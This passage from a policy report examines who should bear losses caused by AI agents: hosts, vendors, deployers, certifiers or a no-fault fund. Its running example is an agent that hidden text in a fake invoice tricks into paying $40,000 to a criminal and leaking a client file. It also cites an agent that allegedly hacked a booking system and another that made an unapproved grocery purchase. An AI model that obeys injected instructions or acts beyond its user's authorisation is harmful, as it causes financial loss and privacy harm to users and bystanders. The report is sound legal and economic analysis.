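One possible condition is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". That presumably includes prompt injection, but the phrase doesn't specify a failure rate or test. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer criticises the decision for not explaining how strong that evidence must be.

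The Commission had been stricter with Apple in a March 2025 decision about outside devices that connect to iPhones. It held that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies deserved access or refuse them simply because it didn't trust them. Wolters Kluwer considers the Android decision inconsistent with this and suggests the Commission may see agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be a good reason to treat them differently, because an assistant that can operate every app on a phone can do much more damage than a pair of headphones.

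Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports Google's argument that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Such an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google still has to prepare for the deadlines.

| Platform | What it must show to refuse an agent | Position in early December 2026 |
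|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Under its own terms, normally no proof of danger; under hacking law, that the agent's maker entered its computers without permission | Perplexity may continue; the case is back in the lower court |
| eBay | Normally no proof of danger, because the ban is part of its user agreement | Ban in force |
| WhatsApp | That the exclusion is objectively necessary | Meta must give access while the investigation continues |
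| Android | That a restriction is strictly necessary and proportionate; for five features, that an assistant fails objective standards | Decision binding; Google's appeal is pending |

The Android decision does not cover directories such as ChatGPT's or Claude's, so the bookkeeping vendor couldn't use it to get back into one. The vendor would need to bring a competition claim, which normally requires proof that the host dominates a market.

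### The case for letting hosts refuse

Hosts can argue that they need to refuse some agents before they have proof that those agents are dangerous. Testing can miss an agent's weaknesses, so a host that must have proof will sometimes have to admit a dangerous agent. Google has warned that giving outside apps deep access to Android risks a security catastrophe, according to Android Authority's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). A host can also inspect and repair its own assistant at any time, but it may not know which model a competitor's assistant currently uses.

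This argument is stronger in emergencies. During the Drift breach, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft products that seemed safe. That was probably sensible given what Salesforce knew at the time. A host that feared a fine for disconnecting a competitor might have waited for better evidence while the thefts continued.

MLex reported that a Commission official called such security objections a "non-argument" because the DMA already lets companies take the steps needed to protect their systems and users. The official's reply addresses the claim that the law forbids protection, but it is less convincing about speed, because a host has to decide within hours and may have to defend its decision years later.

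### The case against a host's veto

An excluded vendor can reply that the host is judging its own competitor. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity says the lawsuit was meant to protect Amazon's income from advertising and from persuading shoppers to buy more. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product threatens both. The Bruegel working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) supports the Android measures because an assistant cannot work effectively on the phone without access to these features.

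Salesforce's own agents were also open to prompt injection, so a host that bans only other companies' agents leaves much of the risk in place. A host whose contracts disclaim nearly all responsibility for outside software also can't easily claim that it needs a veto because it will have to pay for the damage.

The vendor's arguments are strongest against a complete ban and much weaker against a condition that the host also applies to its own agent, such as requiring a person to approve every payment to a new account. A regulator could ask whether the host's own agent would pass the test set for outside agents, and whether a narrower limit would deal with the danger. Narrower limits might be easier to enforce if agents carried verifiable proof of who authorised them and for what, as some have proposed.

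### Who answers for an agent the host had to admit?

Suppose that in late 2027 the property firm's owner installs an assistant from one of Google's competitors on an Android phone. Google would have preferred to refuse the assistant, but it met the standards. The assistant reads a message containing a false invoice, opens the firm's banking app through screen automation and pays the criminal.

Google would argue that it should not have to pay for harm caused by an agent that the law made it accept. The consent rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives that argument some support in cases the directive covers. But Google may have certified the agent, and a court could treat the certificate as Google's approval. If Google protects itself by certifying very few agents, it risks breaking the Digital Markets Act.

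In its explanation of the decision, the Commission doesn't say who would compensate the firm. It says that EU privacy and security laws still apply, that the gatekeeper is responsible for protecting the system's integrity, and that users choose which assistants get access. Each company could cite part of this explanation to argue that someone else is responsible.

It would be reasonable to hold Google responsible for the parts it still controls. If a fault in screen automation let the assistant skip the bank's confirmation screen, or if Google ignored a series of reports about the same fraud, its duty to admit the assistant would be a poor excuse. If the assistant's model treated the fraudulent invoice as genuine, the firm would have a stronger claim against the assistant's vendor than against Google. No EU law expressly divides responsibility this way, and the firm would face the usual obstacles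 to recovering a purely financial loss.

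## How should responsibility be divided?

The host, the vendor and the firm in the bookkeeping case each controlled something that could have stopped the $40,000 payment, so making each company answer for what it controls, though it seems fair, would not single out one of them. Some researchers and policy groups would hold one party mainly responsible, while others would divide the duties or pay the victim from a common fund. Much of their disagreement is about who could prevent the harm most cheaply and who could afford to pay for it.

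### The cheapest-avoider test

One long-standing answer is to place a loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, trace the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who with Jon Hirschoff called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". A company that must pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than it saves.

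The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 firms use the bookkeeping agent, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing $40,000 to a fake invoice. About 20 firms would lose money in a typical year, for an expected total of $800,000. The host could check payments for $100,000 a year and prevent 70% of the loss. The vendor could filter out hidden text for $150,000 and prevent 50%. The firms could check payments by hand, for $500 each, and prevent 80%.

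| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment check by the host | $100,000 | $560,000 | $460,000 |
| Filter by the vendor | $150,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Checks by the firms | $500,000 | $640,000 | $140,000 |

The firms' checks prevent the most fraud, but the host's check has the largest net gain, so under this test the host should bear the loss. If the firms bear it instead, each will still spend $500 to save $640, for a total net gain of $140,000, compared with $460,000 from the host's check. The firms could in theory pay the host to run its check, but 1,000 small firms would struggle to organise and couldn't easily see whether the host was doing the work.

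*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will probably do too little. That is a good reason to share a loss when a second precaution is still worth its cost. Here, the vendor's filter isn't worth its $150,000 cost, because halving the $240,000 of expected loss that remains after the host's check would save only $120,000. If the filter cost $50,000, the vendor should install it too.

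The answer also depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the vendor's computers and contacts the payment service directly, the host might stop only 10% of the loss. The host's check would then save $80,000 but cost $100,000, so the vendor's filter would become the best choice. A rule that made every host liable in the same way would therefore be wrong for some of the four arrangements. A court would have to estimate these figures, because there is little public data on how often agents lose money or how well each safeguard works.

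### Harm to outsiders and vendors who can't pay

The $800,000 includes only the firms' money. Suppose each of the 20 frauds also leaks a client's file, and each client suffers $30,000 of harm. That adds $600,000, and the host's payment check prevents none of it because sending a file is not a payment. The vendor's filter deletes the hidden text before the model reads it, so it can prevent both kinds of harm. With the clients' harm included, the filter would save $700,000, for a net gain of $550,000. The vendor would then replace the host as the cheapest avoider.

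Companies may overlook harm to outsiders. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for platform liability strongest when the victims are bystanders, because a platform that harms its own customers may lose them, but bystanders aren't customers it could lose. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else, so its user had little reason to complain.

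The test also assumes that the party it selects can pay, which is not true of companies that lawyers call "judgment proof". A vendor with $100,000 in assets, for example, can lose no more than that, however much its customers lose, so it may risk bankruptcy rather than spend $150,000 on a filter.

### The case for making the host answer

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a platform that hosts safe and harmful vendors and can spend money on finding the harmful ones. In the model, if harmful vendors can pay for all the damage they cause, making them do so keeps them away, and the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, it helps to make the platform pay for some of the remaining damage. The platform then charges vendors more, which can drive away harmful ones that gain little from being there, and works harder to detect the others.

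Their main model assumes that some vendors are harmful from the start, so it fits the criminals on ClawHub better than it fits the bookkeeping vendor, which was honest but built a weak product.

Spier and Van Loo argue more broadly that the wrongdoer should bear primary legal responsibility and the platform the rest. But if the vendor is bankrupt or has disappeared, the host becomes the first company the victim can collect from. They argue that automated monitoring lets platforms prevent far more harm than they could in the 1990s, especially if they already direct users to particular products. An agent host does this when it recommends connectors during a conversation. A host can also notice when 20 firms report similar frauds, while each firm sees only its own.

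The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that liability for widely sold products does little to make them safer, because customers will already pay more for safe ones. Spier and Van Loo reply that this works only if customers can judge safety, and users of online platforms often can't. A host also has most reason to please customers who are still deciding whether to join. Many of these customers may want help with recipes and care less about security than a firm that has connected its payment account.

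Hua and Spier find that platforms need less liability when users choose each product themselves, as they do in most agent directories. If users bear all the harm themselves and can see how carefully the platform checks vendors, platform liability can even do more harm than good. Hosts could therefore weaken the case for their own liability by publishing better evidence of how they review agents.

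A host that is liable for too much may remove useful agents. Spier and Van Loo give an example in which a product benefits its users by 15, earns the platform 30 and causes harm of 40. The product is worth keeping because its total benefits exceed the harm, but a platform that had to pay for all the harm would lose 10 and remove it. They suggest charging the platform 25, which is the harm minus the users' benefit. The platform would then keep the product, but victims who received only that 25 would be 15 short of full compensation.

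Liability can also discourage hosts from reviewing agents. In two early American internet cases, CompuServe avoided liability for a defamatory publication that it hadn't reviewed, while Prodigy faced liability partly because it moderated its message boards. Spier and Van Loo call this approach a mistake because it rewards a company for taking no precautions. They would ask what the platform could have prevented at a reasonable cost, whether or not it had tried, so a host couldn't avoid liability simply by not reviewing agents. If a platform can't easily detect a problem, they would consider making it responsible only after someone reports it, which might suit agents that run on a vendor's computers.

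Under one approach, a platform would in most cases be liable only if it had been careless, and strict liability would be reserved for exceptionally dangerous activities. To judge carelessness, a court would need to know what a careful agent host does.

### Six minimum duties for directories

Bouzoukas proposes six duties that could serve as that standard. They concern stopping damage quickly and keeping evidence of it, and do not require a marketplace to catch every bad extension.

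| Duty | What the marketplace must do | Effect in the bookkeeping case |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | Know who published each extension, track versions and detect changes | The firm knows which company to pursue |
| Clear access | Explain what the extension can reach and do; give it only the access it needs | The agent can open invoices but not passports |
| Restricted defaults | Limit sensitive actions and prevent rapid, repeated ones | The $40,000 payment could wait for approval |
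| Activity record | Show users what ran, what access it used and what it changed | The owner might notice the payment sooner |
| Kill switch | Quickly disable an extension or one permission, and make sure it stops | Prevents the next fraud, but not the first |
| Removal deadline and notice | Act on abusive extensions within a stated time and tell affected users | May not apply, because the vendor was honest |

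Bouzoukas would also have marketplaces publish the share of extensions with a verified publisher and clear access disclosures, as well as how long they typically take to disable an extension and to remove one they have found malicious. Independent reviewers could check these figures against a sample of each marketplace's records. Governments could require the same evidence through consumer protection law or when they buy software.

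Minimum standards can protect large companies from smaller competitors, particularly if compliance depends on a proprietary certificate. Bouzoukas replies that small marketplaces can meet these duties too, and that reviewers don't need special access to verify them. This reply is convincing for publishers' identities and access disclosures. Activity records and kill switches are harder to provide when the vendor runs the agent, though the host could refuse to list a vendor that won't supply records or stop its agent on request.

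None of the six duties requires the host to compensate anyone. But if courts adopted them as the standard of care, a victim could more easily show that a host had been careless.

### The case for making the vendor answer

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) also uses the cheapest-avoider test but applies it to developers, because they control an agent's design and safety measures, while users usually lack the expertise to change either. This is a strong argument for making the vendor bear the bookkeeping loss instead of the firm. It is less useful for choosing between the vendor and the model provider, because both are developers.

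In Haykel's example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into a grocery account, and OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. A developer could argue that a customer like Fowler was partly to blame for giving the agent access. In five American jurisdictions, including Virginia and Maryland, a customer who is even 1% at fault may recover nothing. The property firm gave its agent far more access than the agent needed, so this rule could defeat the firm's claim.

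To make claims easier, Haykel suggests that courts presume a developer liable if the victim shows that its agent departed from published reliability methods or good industry practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had followed the relevant standards or, where there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) would also hold developers responsible for risks identified in their own system's logs. It makes an exception where users deliberately get around sound safeguards, but nobody at the property firm did that.

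Blaming one vendor is harder when several agents cause the harm together. Srinivasan (2026) describes a chain in which one company's agent hands a job to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Product liability law's rules for components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. A court could hold the company behind the first agent responsible for the whole chain, although nobody there might have known which other agents it would use. If the host's own assistant selected the other agents, that company would be the host. The bookkeeping agent is a single product, so its vendor couldn't rely much on this objection.

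### The case for making the deployer answer

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) puts final responsibility on whoever uses the agent. The argument comes from Promise Theory, which describes how independent parties cooperate. No party can promise what another will do, and anyone who receives a service can refuse it. The vendor is therefore responsible for acting on the model's answer, and the user for relying on the whole chain. Schneier reaches a similar conclusion about companies that replace employees with software.

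There is also a practical argument for giving users some of the responsibility. Only the property firm decided which files to connect, and only the firm knew whether it owed the contractor $40,000. Some members of IMDA's working group in Singapore worried that users would become careless if others always paid for their agents' mistakes.

But people can't make good use of a freedom to refuse if they can't tell what they are accepting. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points to a related unfairness, in which the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the part that caused the error is not. The property firm's employee would be in that position if the agent had presented the false debt as real.

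Burgess accepts that providers remain responsible for serious bugs and that negligence elsewhere in the chain can shift the blame. Whether the firm or the vendor should bear the $40,000 then depends largely on whether acting on hidden text counts as a serious bug. For a payment agent it probably should, because reading strangers' invoices is part of its normal work.

The case for holding the deployer responsible is stronger when the victim is the client, who dealt only with the firm. It seems reasonable for the firm to compensate the client first and then claim from the vendor, if the vendor's contract and the law allow it.

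### Dividing responsibility under certification

Lawmakers can also tell courts to divide the loss. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law does this in some discrimination cases involving automated decisions, dividing the loss between developers and deployers based on their relative fault.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes assigning duties in advance and combining them with certification. It starts from the idea that users should usually be able to authorise an agent to do what they may do in their own account. If a platform can exclude any agent, vendors will invest less, because the platform could shut them out after they build their product. If users can bring in any agent, vendors have too little reason to protect other people. Under the proposed compromise, a platform would have to admit agents that meet a safety standard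 but could refuse the rest.

| Party | What it would mainly answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider (vendor) | Acting beyond its authority; unsafe automation under its control; privacy breaches; missing logs; false claims of compliance |
| Host platform | Excluding certified agents arbitrarily or to favour its own; refusing access without recorded reasons; careless sign-in or interface security |
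| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent; fraudulent instructions; unlawful use; knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review; conflicts of interest; outdated standards; ignoring its own procedures |

Under this division, the bookkeeping vendor would probably answer for the payment and the leaked file. The account holder's list doesn't include the firm's mistake of connecting passports that the agent didn't need. A host whose own model made the payment would presumably count as the agent provider, though the table doesn't cover that case.

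Certification would apply to particular tasks, so permission to compare prices wouldn't include permission to pay. Vendors of high-risk agents might also have to buy insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside for claims. That would help cover claims that small vendors couldn't pay themselves.

Zhang and Xu consider three kinds of certifier. The host knows its own systems best but may want to exclude competitors. A government agency has no such interest but may be too slow. They prefer independent auditors under public supervision when the host competes with the agents it admits.

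Private certifiers have their own conflict of interest because they need customers. Haykel raises this concern about SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certifiers might compete by being lenient, and an audit could become outdated within weeks. Zhang and Xu recognise these dangers and propose published standards, appeals and regular updates. Under their proposal, however, a certifier is liable only for grossly careless reviews, so a victim might recover nothing for an ordinary mistake.

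In their numerical model, certification also helps more by opening platforms than by making agents safer. In an illustrative shopping scenario, greater investment in agents was worth $3.73 billion a year, while the direct reduction in risk was worth $0.05 billion. These figures are not estimates for any real market. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, also aims to open platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require certain platforms to admit authorised outside agents for online shopping and similar tasks.

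If a certificate reduces a vendor's liability, it doesn't have to do so for every claim. One option in Haykel's report is to protect certified developers only from claims by customers who agreed to a contract. The property firm would then lose some of its rights, but its client could still sue.

### Paying the victim first

All these proposals could leave the victim waiting while companies argue about fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. A no-fault fund avoids this delay by paying anyone who can show they suffered a type of harm it covers. According to Haykel, the United States' fund for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

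Haykel suggests that governments could begin with a trial for financial agents, covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. The rules would need to define "unauthorised" to include payments caused by hidden instructions. Otherwise, a fund might reject the property firm's claim because the firm had authorised its agent to pay bills.

In the invented example, a fund that covered the whole $800,000 would need an average of $800 a year from each firm, plus running costs. If the host ran its payment check, the expected loss would fall to $240 per firm, and the check would cost another $100. An insurer could therefore charge much less to customers of hosts that run such a check.

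A voluntary fund could lose its safest members. Suppose two vendors have 500 customers each, and the yearly chance of fraud is 1% with the first vendor's agent and 3% with the second's. Covering each customer costs $400 for the first vendor and $1,200 for the second. If the fund charges $800 per customer, the first vendor has good reason to leave, and if it does, the price for the second vendor's customers rises to $1,200. To prevent this, the fund could charge according to risk or make membership compulsory. Charging accurately for risk requires data on agent failures, which is one reason Haykel recommends a federal programme for reporting incidents.

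Companies may also take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. The American oil spill fund deals with this by paying victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then trying to recover the money from that company. A similar fund for agents could pay the property firm its $40,000 and compensate the client, then pursue the vendor or host. It could afford technical experts and combine many small claims, which a twelve-person firm couldn't easily do.

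The fund would still need a legal rule about who must reimburse it. If the responsible vendor was bankrupt and the law didn't make the host pay what the vendor couldn't, the fund's contributors would bear the loss, including vendors whose agents had never been fooled.
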